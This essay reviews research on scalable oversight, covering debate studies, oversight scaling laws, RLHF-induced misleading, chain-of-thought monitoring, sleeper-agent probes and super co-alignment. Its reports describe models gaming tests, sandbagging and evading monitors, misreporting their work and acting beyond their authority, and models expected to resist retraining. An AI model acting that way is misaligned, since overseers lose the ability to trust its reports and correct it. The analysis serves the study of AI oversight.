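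In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate specific claims about them. They recruited 507 human judges for five conditions. About half started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed, which made a false specific claim more attractive.

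Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = .028). Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. More than two in five were still wrong after the debate, on a question with two answers where random guessing would score 50%. The improvement is good evidence that debate can help, but debate alone would be a poor safety check.

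Groups did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual verdicts by majority vote, accuracy after debate was 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

AI judges gave mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the people did. Still, the results are a reason for caution about any method that replaces the human judge with an AI, as the planner algorithm does.

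Researchers have also begun to train models through debate, with AI judges. In a 2026 study of mathematical reasoning by Wells and colleagues, this training made the answering model more accurate, but its critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking, meaning scoring well without doing the task properly, than in ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In those experiments, the critic had a turn to criticise but no side to defend. It is too early to say which result is typical.

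### How far ahead the AI can be

Most of these experiments don't show how oversight changes as the gap between judge and debater grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, the Houdini. They then related each model's skill in a game to its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

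The ratings are Elo scores, as in chess. The chance that a Guard with rating $E_G$ beats a Houdini with rating $E_H$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A player 400 points behind therefore wins about 9% of the time. The table gives the estimated success of oversight when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
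| Debate | Pick the correct one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is clearly the highest score, but it is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The trend in debate is more hopeful. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attacker more than the overseer, though more capable models mainly wrote backdoors that worked more often, and the working ones were no better hidden.

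These figures already assume that overseers use the best number of steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Each step is easier because the gap between the two models is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Splitting oversight into nested steps can improve the odds of success if the game favours the overseer, but not if neither role has an advantage. Suppose skill in the game rises point for point with general ability, and the system is 400 Elo points ahead of the overseer. If neither role has an advantage, the overseer wins 9% of the time in a single step. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or only 6% together. If the game favours overseers by 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while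 two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simple, that the models were deceptive only because prompts told them to be, and that errors at one step might affect the next. Their models also date from early 2025 or before, so the success rates may not hold for newer models. The most important limitation for the human-to-AI direction is that no human played the Guard, so the study doesn't show how far ahead of people an AI can be before they lose track of it. People could also be at most the first Guard in nested oversight, with AI systems doing all the overseeing after that, which is the situation Mai and colleagues want to avoid.

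### Giving people the cases they are better at

People don't have to oversee everything. In the Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of a task where people still do better than the AI. The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI rater with a search engine correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

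People who review the work of an AI that outperforms them often make the result worse. The DeepMind team avoided this by giving people only the sentences on which the AI was least confident. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and passed the sentence to people when no verdict came up in more than 62% of the runs. On these 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using human verdicts for only these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

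They also tried nine ways to help the human raters on these hard cases. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong, and the effects roughly cancelled. A one-turn debate, with one argument for each verdict, didn't help. Showing only the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected did help. Individual accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not fall where it was wrong. With this assistance and majority voting, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

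This is a rare case of people improving on an AI that was better than they were. But the method sends people only the cases where the AI is unsure. By the study's figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of those were in confident answers that no person saw, so even perfect human raters could not have raised overall accuracy above roughly 93.5%. For safety, the confident errors are probably more worrying.

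Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target". When they ran the task again later, raters from the same pool were more practised and were right 82.7% of the time without help. The search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the hard cases, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

None of this involved superhuman work, since careful human raters had supplied the correct answers. The method would work for a superhuman system only if people still did some things better than the system and could find out which. That seems likely enough for a narrow system. For general systems, Jain and colleagues expect AI's abilities to remain uneven for a while, with unexpected weaknesses that people can make up for. They also argue that people should not fully trust AI raters that might sabotage the process, and that people remain the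 authority on their own preferences. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't show that people could judge the work.

### Debate between superintelligences

In November 2026, Sornwanee worked out a theory of debate among agents that all know the true answer to a question when the human doesn't. Each agent wants the person to choose its answer, and cares a little about whether the person is right:

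$$U = I + \epsilon\, U_{\text{human}}$$

*I* is 1 if the agent wins and 0 otherwise, and $U_{\text{human}}$ is 1 if the person ends up with the truth. There are two possible answers, and if several agents back the winning one, one of them wins at random. ε is positive for an agent that wishes the person well and negative for one that prefers the person to be wrong. λ is positive if the truth is easier to support with evidence than a falsehood. Both ε and λ are small.

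Suppose two slightly hostile agents answer a question in turn, with the second seeing the first's answer, and the truth is slightly easier to support. If they disagree, they present equal amounts of evidence and the truth narrowly wins. So if the first agent lies, the second wins outright by telling the truth, and if the first tells the truth, the second would lose by contradicting it. The first agent foresees this, so both tell the truth.

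Suppose a third agent of the same kind is added. Two agents present more evidence than one, so the slight advantage of the truth no longer decides the outcome. If the first two disagree, the third decides who wins. It will share the victory with one other agent either way, so its slight hostility leads it to back the falsehood. The second agent therefore lies to be on the winning side, and so does the first. Because all three give the same false answer, no debate takes place, and the person has to accept that answer because they may choose only among those offered.

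In general, an even number of debaters gives the truth if the truth is easier to support, and an odd number gives it if the agents wish the person well. Adding one debater therefore changes which condition matters. To choose the right number, a designer would have to know the sign of ε or λ. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with the correct answer were more persuasive, which suggests that λ is positive for questions about stories. It may be negative for other subjects, for instance where the truth is complicated and the falsehood is simple.

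The model makes strong assumptions. Real questions often have more than two answers, and even superintelligent agents won't always know the right one. The person in the model also adds up the evidence without asking why an agent chose to present it, and someone who did ask might behave quite differently.

### Which direction assisted judgement belongs to

A person's verdict on an AI's work can serve both directions of alignment. Developers can use it as training data, which belongs to the AI-to-human direction. It can also change what the person believes or how much they rely on the AI, which belongs to the human-to-AI direction. Shen and colleagues' CHI 2026 workshop proposal similarly separates evaluation, on the human side, from feedback, on the AI side. It describes Hua Shen's work as helping people to "explain, evaluate, and collaborate with AI systems" while using their feedback to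 improve AI.

One way to classify the methods is to ask what the people involved come away with.

| Method | What people do | What they come away with |
|---|---|---|
| Planner algorithm of Mai and colleagues | Train the human-level AI on tasks they can judge | Nothing about the superhuman task |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Supply imperfect labels | Nothing, unless they study the stronger model |
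| Nested oversight | Oversee the first model, at most | A reason to trust that model |
| Debate | Read both cases and decide | A verdict, and arguments for and against it |
| Checking with AI-selected evidence | Judge the cases where the AI is unsure | A verdict, the sources behind it, and practice |

The planner algorithm and weak-to-strong generalization improve the feedback the AI receives. They may be valuable for safety, but they do not answer the objection to the human-to-AI direction, even though the planner algorithm came from a workshop on bidirectional alignment. Debate and evidence-assisted checking come closer to answering it, because they leave a person understanding a little more about the particular question.

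Debates may also help people calibrate their trust. Khan and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancy. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, 61.3% of judgments made after a debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those in which the judge reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Confidence is therefore a useful but weak signal, since only 27.6% of judgments were that confident and a quarter of those were wrong.

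It is less clear whether people learn anything lasting. Carro and colleagues had some people read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same topic. These people were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered about the claim they had seen debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the result was not significantly better than chance (the confidence interval was 49% to 67%), so it is also compatible with no transfer. A larger study could check whether debates make people better critics by testing the judges again some weeks later, on new questions and without a debate.

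## Systems that deceive the people adapting to them

In a debate between two AIs, each has a reason to expose the other's lies. Someone who works with a single AI lacks that protection and depends largely on what the system shows them. If what it shows is misleading, they may follow every step and still reach a wrong conclusion. Deception can therefore undermine the human-to-AI direction of alignment even when the work is simple enough for people to understand.

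### Error, flattery and deception

A system deceives people when it causes them to hold false beliefs about it or its work because this serves its objective. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and run the tests. If the agent runs the wrong tests and reports that the program works, it has made an error. If it endorses the programmer's mistaken theory about the bug because people rate agreeable answers highly, it is flattering the programmer. If it runs no tests and reports that they all passed, because training has rewarded reports of finished work, it is deceiving the programmer.

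Flattery can become deception. An AI system's overly kind review of a business plan is deceptive in this sense if the system's analysis had found the plan unsound and the kinder review earned a better rating.

A system meets the definition if it produces an output because the false belief is rewarded, and would have produced a different one if the truth had been rewarded as much. It does not have to be conscious or have a plan. This is hard to establish from a single output, since the programmer sees much the same cheerful message in all three cases. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute wants monitoring to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. These need different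 responses, because correcting a mistake does not stop a strategy.

### Why adapting can make things worse

People who work with an honest but fallible system usually get better at it, because its errors show them where to be careful. An auditor might check 100 of an AI's 1,000 reports when 50 of the 1,000 are wrong. If the errors fall at random, she will find about five and conclude, correctly, that around 5% of the reports are wrong. If the system can predict which reports she will open and makes its 50 errors in the others, she will find none. She could then calculate with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% are wrong, although the true figure is still 5%. Next month she will probably check fewer reports and give the system harder work.

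Shen and her colleagues recommend this recalibration, but here it leaves the auditor in a worse position each time she does it. A track record fails in the same way if the good results come only from the cases people check. The auditor could protect herself by choosing her sample at random after the system has finished, but only if she can recognize a bad report when she reads it.

In bidirectional alignment, people and AI systems learn about each other, but a system trained on many people's reactions may predict what an auditor will check far better than the auditor can predict what the system will do. In that case, the more people reveal about how they work, the easier they are to mislead.

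### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed a small version of this with ordinary training methods. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. To judge the outputs, the researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

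They used two training signals for the questions, a reward model that imitated careful human judgments on the same task and a general one built from public ratings of chatbots. For the programs, the signal was whether the code passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reasonably imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
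|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the first row, readers were wrong more than half the time on a question with two answers, which is worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so their mistakes were not due to less effort. Even so, incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators made up on the spot. The model had never seen these tests, but training had in effect taught it how people check programs.

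The models were small by today's standards, the time limits were tight, and the third result, from ten programmers, is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The cause is still fairly clear, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at their tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

Whether this counts as deception depends on how one reads "because" in the definition. Training favoured convincing wrong answers because people, or a stand-in for them, approved those answers, which seems to qualify. But nobody intended this, and nobody showed that the model represented its answers as false. The result matters to both directions of alignment because evaluators' approvals are also training data. If developers train the next model on the verdicts of misled people, it may learn to mislead people further. That is a plausible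 extension of the result, but the experiment covered only one round of training.

### The review's safeguards

Shen and colleagues partly anticipated this problem, warning in their 2024 preprint that advanced AI may intentionally mislead people with plausible fabrications. As defences, they propose the oversight tools already mentioned: corrigible designs (systems that people can easily stop and correct), polygraph-like checks, practice for operators, and monitors that learn normal behaviour. These are reasonable for a system that occasionally goes wrong, but less suited to one whose ordinary behaviour is misleading.

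An override works on a dishonest system as well as an honest one, as long as the system can't interfere with it. But an operator has to decide to use it, and has no reason to if the dashboard shows nothing unusual. Mandatory stops at fixed points would help because they don't depend on the operator suspecting a problem.

Someone also needs the authority to stop the system. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), researchers at Oxford and the non-profit SaferAI applied hazard-analysis methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI developer. They based this developer on public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In those disclosures, they found no named person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. They found one named role that could approve a model for temporary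 use before an audit finished, but none that could withdraw it. People inside the companies may well hold these powers.

Operator training depends on feedback, so the instructor has to know which scenarios contain a deception. Trainees will learn to spot only the kinds that somebody has already discovered. The evaluators in the 2024 experiment had warm-up examples and earned more for correct judgments, but they still did worse against the trained model, which made fewer of the errors that people usually look for. Training might do more good by getting operators into the habit of examining an agent's work before they read its explanation. In the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, an agent submits code with its own account of what it did and why, and even a sharp reviewer tends to accept that account.

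Monitors that learn normal behaviour are the least suitable. They miss whatever a system has always hidden, and if it has misled people from the start, they may flag its first honest report as abnormal. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe a milder form of the problem. Code, tests and documents written by AI agents accumulate until reviewers use them as the standard for what looks normal, and any consistent blind spot becomes part of the tests that should catch it. Their method identifies what could go wrong but does not measure how often it does. A monitor that learns normal behaviour could still notice if a system that had been honest for months changed, so its usefulness depends largely on whether people established the baseline under conditions they could check.

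Monitoring also tends to come late and involve few people. Help Net Security reported that, as of June 2026, an AI model at OpenAI reviewed about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic roughly 30 minutes after it occurred, while people at Anthropic read around thirty summaries a week.

Of these defences, only the polygraph-style check examines a system's neurons rather than its behaviour. Before using it, developers had found something easier to read.

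### Reading what a model writes before it answers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that these steps give people a rare opportunity to detect misbehaviour before it happens. Its co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

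The argument starts from the standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models. As the model produces each token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a later layer's result in an earlier layer, the model has to write it down as text and read it back. A long enough series of reasoning steps that depend on one another therefore has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. Because models learn from human writing, they tend to use words in their ordinary senses. So when a task is hard enough, the model has to write some of its reasoning in a form that people can usually understand.

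The second part of the argument is that developers mostly reward the final answer, so the reasoning isn't under direct pressure to look acceptable and may contain things they would penalize in the answer. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests had written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. If this lasted, people could learn about a superhuman system's intentions without relying on what it told them, although an automated monitor would do most of the reading.

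Korbak and colleagues argue that a model may need to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, but may merely tend to on easier ones. The tendency is much less reliable, and a harmful act that takes little reasoning might leave no trace in the text. The written reasoning is also incomplete. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers put hints in test questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later objected that a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations counted as faithful by other measures.

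Korbak and colleagues also warned that the opportunity was fragile. More reinforcement learning might make the reasoning drift away from readable English, and developers might train it to look good, directly or by accident. New architectures might also let models do more of their thinking without words.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to control their written reasoning when asked to, which made it harder for them to hide anything in it.

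Six months later OpenAI reported that this had changed. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. According to Gizmodo, the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) calls the loss of monitorability "substantial".

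These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide, so they show more about what Astra can do than about what it does unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed in innocent text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

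Fewer flags are reassuring only if the flagging works equally well on both models. Suppose monitors flag 1.6% of Sol's tasks and 0.8% of Astra's. If they catch 80% of misbehaviour by either model, the true rate has fallen from 2% to 1%. If they catch 80% of Sol's but only 40% of Astra's, the true rate is 2% for both. Flags based on actions alone would not have this problem, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra. But the better a model is at hiding its reasons, the less we can learn about its alignment from tests that rely on reading them.

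Korbak and his co-authors had accepted that developers might sometimes give up some monitorability, for example when a small decrease allowed a dramatic improvement in alignment. Whether Astra met that standard is debatable. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by the model's "looped" architecture, mainly because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of the 2025 paper, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

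Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor. In a simulated security test by the UK institute, GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, monitored records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many records the comparison covered or explain the decline. The institute points to the risk that models from one family share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models on the full reasoning. Other experiments found that reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they missed from actions alone. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. A plausible explanation seems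 to mislead an AI monitor much as it misleads a human code reviewer.

The trend probably extends beyond one model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures, how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The company's researchers call these measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale up. In testing by the UK institute, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

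### A model that misreported its own work

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that it was worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short on staying within its authority and on how it "communicates back to the user" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

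This is the programmer's problem from earlier, now in a real product, and it doesn't require superhuman ability. Someone working with an agent plans the next step around what it reports, so a false report damages the collaboration even if the work itself is excellent.

Jain also described a trade-off, because a model that keeps stopping to ask permission can become what OpenAI calls "lazy". Users and developers prefer persistent agents, which gives companies a commercial reason to tolerate some of the behaviour. Cancelling a release also protects only the public, and Mint points out that many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release.

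The tests did catch the problem, which is encouraging, but tests are less reliable if models can tell when they are being tested. In a November study of six OpenAI models, which Exame also describes, the models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes examined from real coding work. Models that suspect a test may not behave differently in it, but their suspicion makes good results harder to interpret.

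### Looking inside without the system's help

People may not need a system's cooperation to understand it, because researchers can examine its internal activity directly, as the chess researchers did when they extracted concepts from AlphaZero. If they could recognize dishonesty there, they would again have reliable evidence, and misleading behaviour would matter much less. Shen and colleagues suggest that judging an AI's honesty may require this kind of interpretability, a stricter standard than people apply to one another.

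The early results with a simple "probe" looked excellent. Anthropic researchers took a model's internal activity for two short exchanges, which ask whether the AI is helpful and differ only in whether the reply is no or yes. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction, and the probe scores any new output by how far its activity $z$ lies along that direction:

$$s = (z_{\text{no}} - z_{\text{yes}}) \cdot z$$

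The researchers tested the probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that several of them had earlier trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The probe scored the sabotaged program higher than the sound one in 99.3% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%.

Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone planning it. They strengthened it with a small neural network and tried many settings, but the probe did little better than guessing.

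The probe may have been too crude, or there may have been no lie to find. A model can learn to argue convincingly for wrong answers without representing them as wrong, which misleads people just as much but leaves a lie detector with nothing to detect. If that is what happened, interpretability might work better against a very capable system that knows the truth and conceals it than against a weaker one that has only learned to persuade. That would be good news for overseeing superhuman AI, but the existing evidence comes from deception that researchers planted, and it may not apply to a system that learned to deceive on its own.

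Researchers have to test a probe on known cases of deception, and they can collect those only from work that somebody can check. If developers trained a model until the probe stopped detecting deception, they might also teach it to evade the probe, much as Korbak and his co-authors fear for written reasoning. They wrote in 2025 that making interpretability a reliable tool for overseeing AI agents would take further research breakthroughs. Inc. Russia reports that the company Goodfire now sells monitoring built on small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which is supposedly harder to fake than behaviour. That is plausible, but the sale of such a product is not evidence that it works on a superhuman system.

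### Whether honesty has to come first

Bidirectional alignment can begin with a dishonest AI. OpenAI's testers could find that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work because an agent's actions are recorded separately from what it tells the user. They criticised the system, adjusted their trust in it and refused to release it, all part of the human-to-AI direction. Here human adaptation helped to secure honesty, at least for the users who would otherwise have relied on those reports.

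People need some evidence that the system doesn't produce or control. Simon Willison, the programmer who wrote about Bun, prefers detailed network logs to AI monitors for roughly this reason, according to Inc. Russia. Unpredictable spot checks also provide such evidence, as would interpretability if it became reliable. With this evidence, people can expose a dishonest system and give developers a reason to correct it. If the system is the only source of evidence, adapting to it is unsafe, and better AI literacy would do little to change that.

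People can check less of an AI system's work for deception when that work is superhuman. They can use a log to check whether an agent ran the tests, but not whether it gave its best analysis of a pension system or left out the option that would have reduced its own role. On questions like these, people would have to rely on honesty that developers had instilled and tested on easier tasks. The framework can encourage that testing while people can still catch a lie, but it offers no way to confirm that the honesty carries over to work they can't check.

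## Letting human values change along with a superhuman AI

Most replies so far try to keep people able to judge a superhuman system by following its work, checking it or testing the system's honesty. Some researchers expect this to fail for a general superhuman system and want to base alignment on something else. The clearest example is super co-alignment, in which people and a superintelligence would work out shared values together, and both would change in the process.

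### What super co-alignment proposes

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, start from the worry that people won't be able to give a superintelligence good enough feedback. They doubt that scalable oversight or weak-to-strong generalization will solve this, because a capable model may learn to deceive weaker supervisors without their noticing. It may also stop cooperating, since these methods require the model to keep learning from its supervisors and a superintelligence might have no motive to do so.

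They also think a superintelligence would not, and should not, simply keep conventional human values. They predict that it would be able and willing to improve on those values and would ask for rights of its own, such as privacy and dignity. But they give little argument for these claims about the motives of systems that don't exist yet, and a system that could revise its values might not want to.

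The proposal has an external part, an intrinsic part and a demand on people. In the external part, automated tools look for differences between the AI's values and people's, explain them and correct them. Developers set safeguards with fixed red lines and adjust the safeguards as the AI advances. People still make the final decision.

The intrinsic part aims to build an AI that cares about others without outside pressure. Zeng and colleagues model this on mammals, whose care for offspring gradually widened to mates, kin and the group. An AI would first develop a sense of self, including an awareness of the effects of its actions. It would then acquire theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, and affective empathy, the ability to share those feelings. They expect moral intuition and altruism to grow from these abilities. They want developers to begin while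 people can still control AI, and compare this to teaching a child. In small experiments, agents with some of these mechanisms put others' interests ahead of their own when the two conflicted.

Under bidirectional alignment, human values must evolve too. Zeng and colleagues list provisional principles for both sides. People would respect an AI's privacy and adapt their laws, a superintelligence would practise altruism and ensure safety, and both would commit to mutual trust. They call this a very early design that generations of people and AI systems should revise.

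This is still a roadmap, and nobody has tested whether a sense of self leads to empathy in a system more capable than its makers, or whether such empathy would last. Zeng and colleagues say there is no guarantee that a superintelligence will live in harmony with people, and that failure on either side would mean overall failure. They also acknowledge that a system with a strong theory of mind can use it to deceive people, by hiding things from them and persuading them more effectively. They propose combining firm constraints and empathy with real-time human oversight. But they introduced the intrinsic part because human oversight was likely to fail, so oversight may not catch a system that lacks empathy or deceives people.

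Giving humans the final decision is also in tension with demanding that their values evolve. If a system has helped to form the values by which people decide, their final say protects them less than it seems to. Zeng and colleagues even want the automated oversight to correct people's "strategic and inductive biases", but they don't say who decides which human views count as biases.

### Agreement by moving people

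If agreement is the goal, a powerful system can reach it by changing people. A toy model shows how, though it is only an illustration and doesn't come from Zeng's group or its critics.

People and an AI stand 10 units apart on some question of value, such as how much the interests of machines should count. A process closes the gap as cheaply as it can. Moving people a distance *x* costs $c_H x^2$, and moving the AI a distance *y* costs $c_A y^2$, where *x* and *y* add up to 10. The total cost is lowest when

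$$x = 10 \times \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_H}$$

If the two constants are equal, each side moves 5. If the constant for people is a ninth of the constant for the AI, people move 9 and the AI moves 1. If each side moved 5 instead, the total penalty would be nearly three times as large.

Nobody in this model lies or intends harm. Human values change more than the AI's only because they are easier to change. The gap closes completely in both cases, so anyone who measured success by agreement would rate the two outcomes equally good.

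At present, people would probably have to change less than the AI, because a developer can retrain a model far more easily than anyone can change the values of a billion people. That could reverse if AI systems resisted retraining, as Zeng and colleagues expect, and became very persuasive. A cap on how far human values move would help, much like the limit on human drift in Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment. If the two sides started 10 units apart and people could move at most 2, the AI would have to move at least 8 for them to meet. But somebody would have to measure the movement, and a cap doesn't show whether people changed their values for good reasons.

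Zeng and colleagues also want a superintelligence to put human well-being first, not just agree with people, which the model leaves out. But they give no measure that would distinguish co-alignment from one side adopting the other's values.

### Whose preferences count when preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem formally for a single person. Standard models of AI decisions use one fixed reward function, a rule that scores what happens at each step. In their model, the rule depends on the person's "cognitive state" (θ), which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions and can be changed by the AI's actions.

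In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first scores being shown them at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, three steps of exposure earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which beats leaving him alone. It is maximizing

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

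where *s* is the situation, *a* the AI's action and *H* the number of steps. The important part is the subscript $\theta_t$, because it means that whoever Bob has become by step *t* does the scoring. Replacing it with $\theta_0$ would let the original Bob score everything.

The mathematics doesn't determine whether Bob's earlier or later preferences are right. The same numbers could describe a man who hates exercise until he takes it up, in which case the influence looks welcome. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment, which differ on whose preferences count, and found a flaw in every one.

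| Definition | Whose preferences score the outcome | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it rewards influence even more |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks those preferences in, and can still push people away from them |
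| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Can't help people improve on that path, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person's at this step only | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
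| Privileged reward | One set that somebody declares correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change people |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must find the result at least as good as having no AI | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Initial reward fails in the least obvious way. Derek, another of the paper's examples, dreams of becoming a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial preferences encourages him to do it, which changes his preferences, and then keeps him working as a poet even though he now scores every step at −10. ParetoUD would avoid this, but it is so strict that it permits only inaction in Bob's case.

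Recommender systems trained to maximize engagement already come close to optimizing real-time reward. RLHF comes close to optimizing final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Super co-alignment has a similar problem, although Carroll and colleagues don't discuss it. Zeng and colleagues want AI to stay aligned with humanity's evolving values. Unless they exclude changes the AI caused, this is close to real-time reward for a whole society. Asking people again at regular intervals doesn't solve the problem, since the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories. The planner algorithm has the same problem, because people would regularly retrain its human-level AI to keep up with their values.

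The examples are tiny, so they show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. Two definitions also rely on knowing how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI, and ParetoUD compares every outcome with the AI doing nothing. Researchers can sometimes estimate such a baseline for one user of one app, but nobody can observe a society like ours that never had AI. In the model, people also have no direct way to say how they want their preferences to change. For example, Bob might have asked never to become a conspiracy theorist, whatever he came to think later.

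Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably well without a theory of how to account for changing values. This is somewhat reassuring, but a superhuman system and its user would not have the roughly equal influence over each other that friends have.

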